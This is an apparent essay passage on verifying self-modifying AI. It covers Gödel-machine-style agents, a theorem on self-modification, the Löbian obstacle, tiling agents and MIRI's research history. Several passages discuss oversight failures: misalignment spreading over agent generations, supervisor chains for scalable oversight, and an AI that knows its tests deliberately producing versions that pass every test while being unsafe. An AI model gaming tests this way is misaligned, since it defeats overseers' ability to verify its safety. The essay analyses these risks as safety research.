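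The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine don't control the archive, the choice of parents or the tests, which are much like the fixed steps around the pool planner. But the tests measure programming skill, and safety depends on the isolated environment in which the agents run. Zhang and colleagues warn that misalignment could grow over generations if the tests leave out safety. Liu and colleagues add that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

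*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also gives up the fixed tests. Its evaluators evolve along with the agents, though each evaluator stays frozen for a period while it grades them. AI writers evolved this way raised their acceptance rate with a panel of reviewers from 21.8% to 40.5%. A changing test may well help produce better papers, but for safety it would bring back the original objection, because evidence that one test was reliable may not apply to the test that replaces it.

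### Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper argues that no scheme of this kind can work for a general AI. Let Φ be the computable operator that turns each program into its next version, and let *P* be the set of functions that count as safe. Suppose also that a program with no output is not safe. The theorem then needs two conditions:

- If two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function.
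- Φ is disruptive, which means that it leaves the silent program unsafe and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its next version have the same safety status. The proof correctly applies Rice's theorem. The property is semantic by the first condition and non-trivial by the second, since the silent program has it and some safe program lacks it.

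Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing, and that such a system is no longer general. The pool planner is a counterexample. Let *P* contain the functions that give a dose of at most 50 grams for every number of swimmers, so that a planner that never gives a dose is unsafe, as the theorem requires. Let Φ return the proposed replacement if its proof is valid, and the same planner otherwise. If the present planner is safe, so is the next one, so Φ is not disruptive and the theorem doesn't apply. The planners with a different *k* each time also show that behaviour can change for ever while every version has a certificate.

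The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem even when both conditions hold. The paper shows that they can hold with an example in which a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ deletes all its outputs except the one for input 0. Every safe program then becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one isn't. The undecidable question is whether the present version is safe, and the conclusion takes its safety as known.

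For some other operators, persistence is undecidable. Suppose each planner's code has a comment describing a machine *M*, and Φ adds the routine with the 60-gram dose to the planner, using that *M*. Even if the present planner is known to be safe, the next one is safe only if *M* never halts. So there is no general guarantee for an AI that may use any rule to rewrite itself, which is a good reason to restrict the rule.

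Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for one kind of restriction. If a shield allows only a small, fixed set of changes, Φ may not be disruptive, and the theorem then doesn't apply, though the AI loses some of its capacity to improve. For proof-carrying code, though, the paper describes a system that halts after each change until someone verifies the new version, and Gumbau Mezquita objects that this verification has no general guarantee of being correct. But the program around the planner checks the proof before it installs anything, and the old planner keeps working in the meantime, so planning for the pool never stops and no unverified planner runs. The checker also only has to check a finite proof rather than judge an arbitrary program. By the paper's definition, such a system is no more disruptive than a shield.

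The paper is right that the AI must then give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex. One could also reply on the paper's behalf that an AI under such a rule isn't general, because its self-modification is restricted. But that definition requires a general AI to be free to turn itself into an unsafe program, so it is unsurprising that nobody can guarantee its safety.

### Who checks the checker?

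Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a simple checker isn't enough, using a second AI to supervise the first starts an endless chain of supervisors. A supervisor that can judge everything a general AI does must be at least as expressive as that AI, so it is itself a general, self-modifying AI, and the theorem applies to it too. However many supervisors people add, the top one remains uncertified. The paper applies this argument to proposals for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for example by debating each other.

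The argument depends on the claim that a weaker supervisor would miss things. The paper supports this claim with a supervisor that sees an AI's outputs on a limited set of inputs. A rewrite could change the output on one input outside this set, and the supervisor would not detect the change. But a proof checker checks a proof about the code, and one line about the smaller of two numbers can cover every possible number of swimmers. The checker can therefore be much simpler than the planner, and it never has to modify itself. People can verify it once, as Cai and colleagues did with Keel, and the chain of supervisors ends there. They still have to trust the axioms, the hardware and the safety statement.

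The paper's argument is much stronger against tests. Suppose version *t* of the planner gives correct doses for up to *t* swimmers and 60 grams for any larger number, while its tests cover only up to *t* swimmers. Every version then passes all its tests but is unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to any method that checks finitely many outputs and approves a program if they are all correct. That includes the benchmarks of the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, and any arrangement in which one AI judges another only by its past behavior. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident, but an AI that knew the tests could produce it on purpose.

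## What is the Löbian obstacle?

Suppose a self-modifying AI hands over only to a successor that comes with a proof of safety. People who trust the proof system believe its proofs are right, so they can conclude that every later version will be safe. An AI that does all its reasoning inside the same system can't complete this argument, because it can't prove that the system's proofs are right. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The name comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

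### Löb's theorem and its proof

Let *F* be a consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so we can code them as whole numbers, much as Turing coded his machines. "*F* has a proof of *P*" then becomes a statement about whole numbers, which can be written as a formula of *F*. Logicians write this formula as □*P*. As with any other formula, *F* may prove it, refute it or do neither.

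The formula □*P* → *P* means "if *F* has a proof of *P*, then *P* is true". Anyone who trusts *F* accepts this for every *P*. By Löb's theorem, *F* proves □*P* → *P* only if it proves *P*. For example, if *F* has no proof of Goldbach's conjecture, it also can't prove "if *F* has a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true".

The argument uses three rules about □:

- Checking: if *F* proves *P*, then *F* proves □*P*. A proof is a finite text, and *F* can confirm by arithmetic that each of its lines is correct.
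- Joining: *F* proves □(*P* → *Q*) → (□*P* → □*Q*). Given a proof of *P* → *Q* and a proof of *P*, one can put them together to get a proof of *Q*, and *F* can verify that this always works.
- Inner checking: *F* proves □*P* → □□*P*. This is the checking rule again, but now *F* itself proves that the rule holds.

The argument also uses a sentence that refers to itself, which *F* can form much as a program can reproduce its own text. For any *P*, there is a sentence *S* that *F* proves equivalent to □*S* → *P*. In words, *S* is "if *F* proves this sentence, then *P*".

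Now suppose that *F* proves □*P* → *P*. Then it also proves *P*, as follows:

1. *F* proves *S* → (□*S* → *P*), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By checking, *F* proves □(*S* → (□*S* → *P*)). Joining, used twice, turns this into □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*).
3. By inner checking, *F* proves □*S* → □□*S*. Together with step 2, this gives □*S* → □*P*.
4. We supposed that *F* proves □*P* → *P*, so it now proves □*S* → *P*.
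5. *S* is equivalent to □*S* → *P*, so *F* proves *S*.
6. By checking, *F* proves □*S*.
7. Steps 4 and 6 together give *P*.

*F*'s trust in its own proofs comes in only at step 4, where it goes from "*P* has a proof" to *P*.

If *P* is the false statement 0 = 1, then □*P* → *P* amounts to "*F* has no proof of 0 = 1", or equivalently, "*F* is consistent". By Löb's theorem, *F* could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a set of lecture notes, explains that Gödel announced it at the end of his 1931 paper.

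None of this is a reason to doubt *F*, and people who trust it can still add the axiom that its proofs are right. But they can't give a system the axiom that its own proofs, including those that use the new axiom, are right. The system would then prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, and therefore every *P*, including 0 = 1. The LessWrong post *AI reflection problem* describes this as the naive way to build an AI that trusts its own proofs.

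For any particular text *t*, though, *F* can prove "if *t* is a proof of *P*, then *P*". If *t* is a valid proof, *F* proves *P* by using it, and if it isn't, *F* proves that *t* contains an error. As a commenter on that post pointed out, this doesn't help an AI that is choosing a successor, because the AI would have to accept in advance every proof that the successor might find.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

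Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an agent a tiling agent if its decision rule allows it to build very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, the agent has a goal *G*. It may get ideas for actions from anywhere, but it performs an action *b* only if it finds a proof in *F* that *b* achieves *G*.

Suppose one possible action is to build a successor with the same goal, the same rule and the same proof system, but a faster processor. The agent would like to reason like this:

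1. The successor will perform an action *b* only if *F* proves that *b* achieves *G*. (The agent can see this from the successor's code.)
2. If *F* proves that *b* achieves *G*, then *b* does achieve *G*.
3. So whatever the successor does will achieve *G*, and building it is a good idea.

Step 2 has the form □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "*b* achieves *G*", and the agent needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *F* proves step 2 only for actions that it already proves will achieve *G*. So the agent can't approve the successor by this argument, even though the only difference between them is speed.

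Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who attended MIRI's workshops, set out the same reasoning in an interview with the institute's director, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013). Fallenstein noted that step 2 looks reasonable. The designers trust the proof system, or they would have given the AI a different one, "so why shouldn't the AI do the same?"

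The agent could avoid step 2 by working out what the successor will do in each situation and proving separately that each action is good. Yudkowsky objected that if a builder can work out its successor's actions in advance, the successor can't be more intelligent than the builder. At a workshop in April 2013 he turned this into a requirement, the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a builder may reason about a successor's actions and observations only in general terms, such as "whatever it does, it will have a proof". A builder that goes through the cases one at a time is also limited to very small successors. If it can examine a million cases, then the successor's observations, actions and world states can have only a million combinations, or about 20 bits.

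### Why this isn't Rice's theorem again

The obstacle resembles the undecidability results. Fallenstein described Löb's theorem, the halting problem and several other famous results as examples of diagonalization, a type of argument that applies a system to itself. The sentence *S* has much the same role in Löb's proof as the program *q* has in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

But the obstacle can arise even when nothing about the case is undecidable. Suppose the planner for the swimming pool proposes a replacement that must find a proof in *F* that a dose is at most 50 grams before giving it. This replacement would give 51 grams only if *F* proved that 51 is at most 50. Nobody who trusts *F* would worry about that, and comparing the two numbers takes only simple arithmetic.

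Yet *F* can't prove that the replacement will never give 51 grams, at least if the replacement could find any proof that exists. *F* proves that 51 is greater than 50, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that 51 is at most 50. If *F* could prove that it never does so, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the checker rejects the replacement.

Rice's theorem still lets a designer avoid the programs on which a checker fails, but the Löbian obstacle stops an agent from approving the program it would most naturally build, a better copy of itself. Fallenstein insisted in 2013 that work on the obstacle had nothing to do with getting around undecidability, and that the worry wasn't about safe changes that happen to lack proofs, most of which an AI could do without.

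### How trust runs down

An agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker proof system than its own. Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) illustrates this with a game against Professor Quirrell, a Harry Potter villain. The player starts with one point. In each round, Quirrell shows the player a program, and the player can take the winnings, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the game continues, but the program Quirrell just showed makes the next decision.

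Quirrell will cause a self-destruction if he can. The player should therefore double only if the program is safe, meaning that it never self-destructs and never passes control to an unsafe program.

PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA(1) adds the axioms that whatever PA(0) proves is true, PA(2) adds the same for PA(1), and so on. The player AI(*n*) searches an enormous but fixed number of theorems of PA(*n*). If it finds a theorem that Quirrell's program is safe, it doubles. Otherwise, it takes the winnings.

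Suppose AI(7) is playing and Quirrell shows it AI(6). AI(6) will double only if PA(6) proves the next program safe, and PA(7) includes the axiom that PA(6)'s proofs are right. So PA(7) proves that AI(6) is safe, and AI(7) doubles. If Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of itself instead, PA(7) would have to prove that its own proofs are right. It can't, so AI(7) takes the winnings.

If Quirrell happens to show AI(6), AI(5) and so on down to AI(0), the score doubles seven times, to 128. AI(0) is then in control. It can still approve a program that always takes its winnings, because that program relies on no proofs, but it can't approve any player of its own kind.

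No version can approve a successor with a higher number. To approve AI(7), an AI that reasons in PA(6) would have to trust the proofs of PA(7). These include all the proofs of PA(6), so the AI would have to trust its own proof system.

A designer could start with AI(1,000,000,000) and have enough levels for a billion successors. The levels differ so little for everyday mathematics that the loss would probably not matter for a long time. But the designer has to fix the number in advance, and the AI uses up a level even if it only moves to a faster processor, unless it can justify that change in some other way. Yudkowsky (2013) described the aim in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* as a successor that trusts as much mathematics as the original.

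### From a mailing list to a research program

The question goes back at least to October 2004, when Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, raised it on the SL4 mailing list as a difficulty for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Yudkowsky wrote that to switch to a new proof checker, the machine has to prove that if the new checker accepts *P*, then *P* is true. His opening message already mentioned Löb's theorem and claimed that Tarski had used it to show that no consistent language can define its own truth, though Tarski's result is about twenty years older than Löb's. Michael Roy Ames, another member, didn't see the problem and replied that people accept a reasonable level of doubt and move on, so they don't "go 'up in flames'".

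Ben Goertzel and the programmer Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky was asking for too much. Dai argued that a new checker is only meant to save time, so the machine only has to prove that it accepts the same theorems as the old one. The machine can prove this without assuming that either checker is sound.

Yudkowsky answered that a Gödel machine has to prove that a change is an improvement, and doing the same thing faster isn't always an improvement. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it a painful shock, a faster version will get more shocks. To count speed as a benefit, the machine has to assume that its present reasoning is good, and Löb's theorem makes this assumption hard to build in. Designers could write a separate test for new checkers, but the machine would no longer judge every part of itself by the same standard. Dai replied that well-chosen axioms in the first checker would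 be enough.

In the Löbian obstacle, a machine can't prove that a faster copy of itself would be useful, even though anybody who trusts its proof system can see that it would be. This is an awkward case for Schmidhuber's (2005) view that Gödel's limits on proof "should not worry us", since humans face them too.

In August 2008 Yudkowsky explained the theorem for a wider audience in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* and applied it to human thinking in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*. According to a summary of the second post, people should trust a thought because trustworthy rules produced it, and never just because they think it. He discussed the problem again in a talk at the institute's 2011 Singularity Summit. By August 2012 it was the first question in his talk on open problems in Friendly AI.

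That November, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff spent a week on it at a workshop with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. Christiano came with the idea of replacing proof with probability. The group showed that one version after another couldn't work, then found one that looked promising a day after the workshop was supposed to end. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser said he had shifted his own focus from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of 2013. A second workshop followed in April, and the draft on tiling agents, about 20,000 words long, came out in June.

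When Yudkowsky announced the obstacle, he warned that a realistic AI would work very differently from his simple model. He defended the model by comparing it to chess. Someone who can't say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power, he argued, doesn't understand the game well enough to write a practical chess program. He thought that someone who can't solve the idealized problem of self-trust is likewise far from being able to build a stable self-modifying AI, though he wasn't sure the comparison held. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same obstacle in agents modelled on Gödel machines.

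### Does an AI need proofs at all?

The case for studying the obstacle depends on the view that a self-modifying AI would rely on something like proof. Fallenstein expected a practical AI to use probabilities for most things, but thought that changes to its own goals and reasoning needed much greater certainty. If each rewrite had a risk of failure below one in 100 billion, the AI would have at least a 99% chance of getting through a billion rewrites without one.

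Fallenstein argued that an AI can't get this certainty by running many trials, because nobody can simulate beforehand how an early rewrite will turn out once the AI has become far more capable and spread through the solar system. That leaves abstract reasoning, and formal proof is the only known way to be extremely confident in its conclusions.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who worked on machine learning and verification, wrote that he would instead start with a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. Fallenstein explained the idea with a slightly more general process. Let *X* be a number between 0 and 1 that measures the health of the AI's situation, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose the AI chooses its actions so that the expected future value of *X* is never lower than the present value. Since *X* is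 at most 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is still above 0. So if *X* starts at 0.99, the chance of never having a catastrophe is at least 99%, even if the AI runs forever and every step involves some risk.

This improves on a fixed limit for each step, because the AI can take a larger risk now if it expects to be safer later. But, as Fallenstein said, it mostly restates what designers want. They would still have to find a suitable *X* and show that each rewrite doesn't lower the expected value of *X*, which again means predicting what a more capable successor will do.

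Muehlhauser raised the practical concern that formal verification scales badly and takes a lot of human labour. Fallenstein expected future AIs to cope with this because they wouldn't get tired of writing out long, boring proofs. That was a good forecast for ordinary software, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries have since shown.

### Steinhardt and Fallenstein on program analysis

Steinhardt and Fallenstein had their longest argument in November 2013, in the comments on Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. Steinhardt thought the Löbian obstacle was a poor choice of problem for two reasons. First, people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well in spite of Löb's theorem, and he saw no argument that AIs would be different. Second, researchers in program analysis routinely prove facts about programs although the general problem is undecidable. He said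 that if MIRI thought these researchers' tools wouldn't be enough for an advanced AI, it should explain why.

Fallenstein called the second example "pretty terrible", because everybody who knows the halting problem well also knows that many useful classes of programs can still be analyzed. MIRI applied Löb's theorem directly to an AI that approves a successor because the successor will act only on proofs. This argument didn't depend on undecidability.

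Steinhardt then described how an AI might do without that reasoning. Imagine a program that repeats three steps:

1. Choose an action, using a routine called chooseAction.
2. Update its description of the world.
3. Calculate a utility, a number for how good the new situation is.

The program tries to verify that from some point on a new routine, chooseAction2, will always give a higher utility than the old one. Steinhardt said this is probably undecidable for arbitrary routines, but the AI can pick a routine that is easy to analyse. For instance, it can divide all the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record which groups the new routine might lead to from each group, including some transitions that can't really happen. The question is then about a finite machine, and a standard algorithm can answer it.

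If this was too limited, the AI could require every change to come with a proof of safety. It would reject some safe changes, but Steinhardt didn't think this was a serious loss. He agreed that an AI can't approve a change just because its successor will act only on proofs. In his view, MIRI was developing a whole subfield of logic to rescue a naive strategy when it could have used a better one.

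Fallenstein replied that MIRI had started by requiring a proof for each change. Steinhardt evidently thought that an AI with this requirement would be safe, so he must have been inferring that a change is safe if there is a proof of its safety. He was willing to deny the AI this same inference.

People need this step because they can't study the later versions. Version 1,000,000 will use design principles they don't understand, chosen by version 999,999, which is much more intelligent than they are. Their only argument for its safety is that a safe builder built it, that another safe builder built that one, and so on back to version 1. Version 1 isn't very intelligent either, Fallenstein said, so it must be able to reason in the same way. Program analysis is good at arguments like "this counter falls in every round, so the loop ends", but here the AI has to argue that the program it creates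 will reason correctly about that program's own successor.

Steinhardt is right about simple cases like the pool. A replacement that compares its dose with 50 directly, instead of looking for a proof, does the same job, and *F* can prove in one line that it is safe, so the AI gives up nothing by choosing it.

His finite analysis has a problem when the new routine can also replace itself. If chooseAction2 may later install any routine that has a proof, the list of possible transitions has to include everything that any later routine could do. Without further information, that is everything the machine can do, so the analysis rules nothing out. To shorten the list, the AI would have to use the fact that routines with proofs are safe, which *F* can't prove. So Fallenstein is right about an AI that, like the tiling agent, judges a successor by all its long-run results.

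Version 1 doesn't have to reason about version 1,000,000, however, because its designers can do that themselves and give it a rule to follow. The earlier definition of a trustworthy version provides such a rule. Its two conditions, no forbidden act and no handover without a valid proof, are facts about version 2's code. Version 1 doesn't have to prove that the conclusions of valid proofs are true, so it can approve even an exact copy of itself, and trust doesn't weaken from one version to the next. People outside the system who believe that those conclusions are true can conclude that every version is safe.

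The disadvantage is that the AI follows a rule it can't justify by its own standards. Yudkowsky raised a related objection to designs that treat "modify myself" differently from every other action. An AI can also build a separate machine out of transistors, which a rule about handing over control wouldn't cover. Designers could extend the rule to everything the AI creates, but they would then have to define what counts as creating a successor. Publishing a design or persuading an engineer to write a program might count.

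The two also disagreed about what human reasoning shows. Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer copy of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that a copy using careful but ordinary human reasoning would either end up with different values or realize that it couldn't be sure enough and stop. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedges, that this was their main disagreement. He thought there was probably some way of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to formal logic, avoids Löb's theorem and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and asked how anyone would find it.

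Steinhardt complained that MIRI's arguments looked "really fishy" when he tried to think of concrete cases, and that every case he knew from AI and verification counted against them. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic self-modifying AI, because nobody could yet write down any realistic general AI. This was a fair answer, but it did not show that the obstacle mattered in practice.

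Christiano, who also took part, made a more modest case for the research. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result on probability. But he argued that people somehow reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, and that nobody had a formal system that captured this. Understanding how people do it could still be important, he thought, even though they already manage it.

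## What did research on the Löbian obstacle achieve?

Between 2012 and 2016, researchers found several ways for an agent that relies on proofs to approve a successor as strong as itself. They also found a way for a reasoner to use probabilities instead of proofs and largely trust its own probabilities. These results solve a good part of the formal puzzle, though each has drawbacks. None shows developers how to build or check a neural network.

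### Towers that never end

In the scheme with AI(7) and AI(6), each successor must use a weaker proof system than its builder, so the chain of successors eventually ends. An obvious fix is to number the systems the other way. *F*(0) has the axiom that *F*(1)'s proofs are right, *F*(1) has the same axiom about *F*(2), and so on forever. No system assumes that its own proofs are right, and there is always another system for the next successor to use.

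Unfortunately, this makes the systems inconsistent. Adding 1 to every level number in a proof in *F*(0) gives a valid proof in *F*(1). So if *F*(0) proved 0 = 1, *F*(1) would prove it too. *F*(0) can prove this, and it has the axiom that *F*(1) proves nothing false, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.

In a 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the tower by adding a condition: *F*(*n*) now trusts *F*(*n* + 1) only if the number *n* doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Checking this for any particular *n* takes only arithmetic, so each system still trusts the next. But *F*(0) can't prove that the condition holds for every *n*, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. The argument that raised all the level numbers therefore fails, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff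 prove that the new tower is consistent.

However, the old argument still works in *F*(0) if every guard is assumed to hold, and it leads to a contradiction. *F*(0) therefore proves that some guard fails, and hence that ZF is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. An agent built on *F*(0) could trust an endless line of successors, none weaker than ordinary arithmetic, but it would start with a theorem that is almost certainly false.

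### A number with no fixed value

Parametric polymorphism, an idea of Fallenstein's that the draft also presents, avoids the false theorem. It adds a new symbol, κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms never specify. The system *F*<sub>κ</sub> consists of ordinary axioms plus the following one for every statement *P*:

κ > 0 → (□*P* → *P*[κ − 1])

Here □ refers to proofs in *F*<sub>κ</sub>, and *P*[κ − 1] is *P* with κ − 1 in place of κ. If *P* doesn't mention κ, the part in brackets is exactly the self-trust that Löb's theorem normally rules out. *F*<sub>κ</sub> has this self-trust only on the condition that κ is above 0, which *F*<sub>κ</sub> can't prove.

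Suppose an agent performs an action only if *F*<sub>κ</sub> proves that no forbidden act will follow in the next κ steps. If it finds no such proof, it switches itself off. One possible action is to build a successor with the same rule and the same proof system, which takes one harmless step. The agent can now reason as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there are no steps in which anything could go wrong. So suppose that κ is above 0.
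2. The successor will perform an action *b* only if *F*<sub>κ</sub> proves that no forbidden act follows *b* in the next κ steps.
3. By the new axiom, no forbidden act follows *b* in the next κ − 1 steps.
4. Building the successor takes one harmless step. Together with the κ − 1 steps after it, this makes κ steps without a forbidden act.

So *F*<sub>κ</sub> proves that building the successor meets the agent's own standard, and the agent builds it. The successor can use the same argument to build its own successor. Every generation uses the same axioms, so the formal system doesn't get weaker.

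People also need a reason to believe what *F*<sub>κ</sub> proves. When κ is 0, the new axioms require nothing, so they are true. Now suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is some number *n*. Then everything *F*<sub>κ</sub> proves is also true when κ is *n*. When κ is *n* + 1, the new axioms require that whatever *F*<sub>κ</sub> proves is true with *n* in place of κ, which we have just shown. So the axioms are true for every value of κ. An action that the agent has proved safe for κ steps is therefore safe for any number of steps, so the forbidden act never happens.

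The agent itself can't draw this last conclusion, and it's unclear how it should interpret κ. The method also suits only goals that split into steps, such as "never open the vent", and not goals such as "cure this disease eventually". With a goal like the latter, if the successor acts on a proof that it will succeed provided κ is above 0, its builder can conclude only that the successor will succeed provided κ is above 1, which doesn't meet the builder's own standard.

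This restriction is justified because a designer can go wrong by giving an agent too much trust in its successors as well as too little. Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 paper on self-reference illustrates this with the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to press a button on some day, no matter which. Each day it leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. With full self-trust, the agent could argue that tomorrow's version will either press the button or leave it because of a proof that a later version will press it, and that the button gets pressed in both cases. The agent would therefore leave the button alone, as would every later version, and the button would never be pressed.

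### Probabilities that describe themselves

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz took a different route in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a draft from June 2013. Since a consistent language can't define its own truth, the draft gives each sentence a probability instead, and adds a symbol P to the language for these same probabilities. It then requires the system to know its own probabilities to any degree of accuracy short of perfect:

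if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

Suppose a sentence *G* states that its own probability is below 0.5. If its probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and therefore of *G*, so the probability would be 1. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain of that too, so *G* would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is below, equal to or above 0.5. This small uncertainty is enough to avoid the contradiction.

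The draft proves that such probabilities exist, but no algorithm can compute them. It was also unclear how an agent could use them, and the draft on tiling agents summarizes the result without offering a decision rule based on it. Nobody yet knew how much of the reflection principle the system could believe about itself.

### Weaver's notion of assertibility

In December 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver answered the tiling draft with another change to the logic. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers a machine M that may act only when it has established that some condition holds. M learns that another machine, M′, has proved the condition in the same system. M can't infer the condition from the existence of a proof, so it has to get the proof from M′ and check it line by line.

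Weaver proposes changing what M needs before it may act. He adds a new predicate, "assertible", to Peano arithmetic and shows that any such system that is right about arithmetic effectively verifies its own soundness. M can then act on the fact that the condition is assertible.

This works because Weaver assumes that whatever holds is assertible, but not that whatever is assertible holds. Let *L* be the sentence "*L* is not assertible". If *L* held, it would be assertible, and so it wouldn't hold. Therefore *L* is false. If Weaver also assumed that whatever is assertible holds, *L* couldn't be assertible, since it's false. But then *L* would be true, which is a contradiction. Weaver also doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false, because the system would then prove that a contradiction is assertible.

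The drawback is that M has to act on a weaker claim. It can establish that its action is assertibly safe, but it can't infer from this that the action is safe. Somebody outside the system has to be confident that the system is right about arithmetic. Weaver (2025) continues this work in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, which combines assertibility with a truth predicate and proves that the resulting system is consistent.

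### Vingean reflection and a working theorem prover

By 2014 MIRI treated the obstacle as part of a wider subject, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call Vingean reflection in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Vingean reflection is the study of reliable ways to reason about agents more intelligent than the reasoner, and it is one of four topics in their plan for designing highly reliable agents. They leave out program verification, which they consider crucial, because plenty of other people already work on it.

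Like Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein defend this kind of theory by comparing it to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, couldn't be a machine. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess does. More than a century later Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar account of general reasoning before anyone built a machine that reasoned better than people.

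Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar brought the subject closest to working software in a 2015 paper on HOL, a logic that several proof assistants use. They built a copy of HOL inside HOL and wrote a program that automatically proves theorems connecting the two. The theorems assume the existence of inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist. If a formula has a proof in the copy that assumes *n* of these cardinals, then the formula is true, provided that *n* + 1 of them exist. This allows proofs about programs that check proofs about further programs, to a depth limited by *n*. The paper also applies the method to a variant of parametric polymorphism.

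Its test case was an operating system that may replace its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. An outside computer scientist wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) that this was the first system to support such towers of any depth in a general-purpose theorem prover. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project straight away. But Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't yet verified a self-updating program, and there was no working proof checker inside HOL for such a program to use.

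This result is probably the closest to being usable today, because it concerns ordinary code, and AI can now write very long proofs about such code. But a designer may not need it. The fixed checker around the swimming pool's planner already allows endless updates with proofs, as long as nobody wants to update the checker.

### Logical induction

In its other line of work, MIRI tried to find a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. For example, nobody knows the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to give a probability of about 1/10 to its being 7. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so ordinary probability theory requires the probability to be 0 or 1, even for somebody who can't work out which.

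Two MIRI papers from April 2016 each solved part of the problem. *Inductive Coherence* describes probabilities that respect logical relations. For instance, if two statements are known to exclude each other, their probabilities add up to at most 1. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* describes predictions that pick up patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of the digits. The simple methods for achieving these two properties turned out to be incompatible. The attempt to combine the properties led to *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and four colleagues, later that year.

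Their method resembles a market. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence in a growing list, and a share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true. The traders are programs that quickly calculate what to buy and sell. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "this digit of π is 7" stayed at 30 cents for each of an endless series of far-off digits. A trader could sell a share in each, pay out 1 dollar about a tenth of the time, and make an average of 20 cents a share indefinitely. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences must therefore settle near 10 cents until there is time to compute the digits.

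The same reasoning produces a kind of self-trust. If there is good reason to expect that a sentence's price will be at least 95 cents next month, its price today should already be about that high, or a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. In the long run, then, a logical inductor treats its later beliefs as better informed than its current ones, even before calculating them. This is close to the trust that a tiling agent needed to have in its successor. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it, because the inductor never treats its later beliefs as certain to be right.

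Unlike the probabilities in Christiano's draft, such prices are computable, but the known algorithm is far too slow to be practical. The guarantees also cover only what happens eventually, so the prices on any given day may be bad, with no warning. A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, so it needs a rule for choosing actions before anyone can ask whether it would approve a successor.

### The 2016 reviews

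In 2016, Open Philanthropy, which was considering a large grant to MIRI, had eight outside academics and four technical advisers assess five of these results. The advisers were Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei, and Christiano and Steinhardt, who had argued with Fallenstein in 2013. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its theoretical agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It judged the total output to be about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It had considered giving MIRI 1.5 million dollars a year for two years, but gave it 500,000 dollars.

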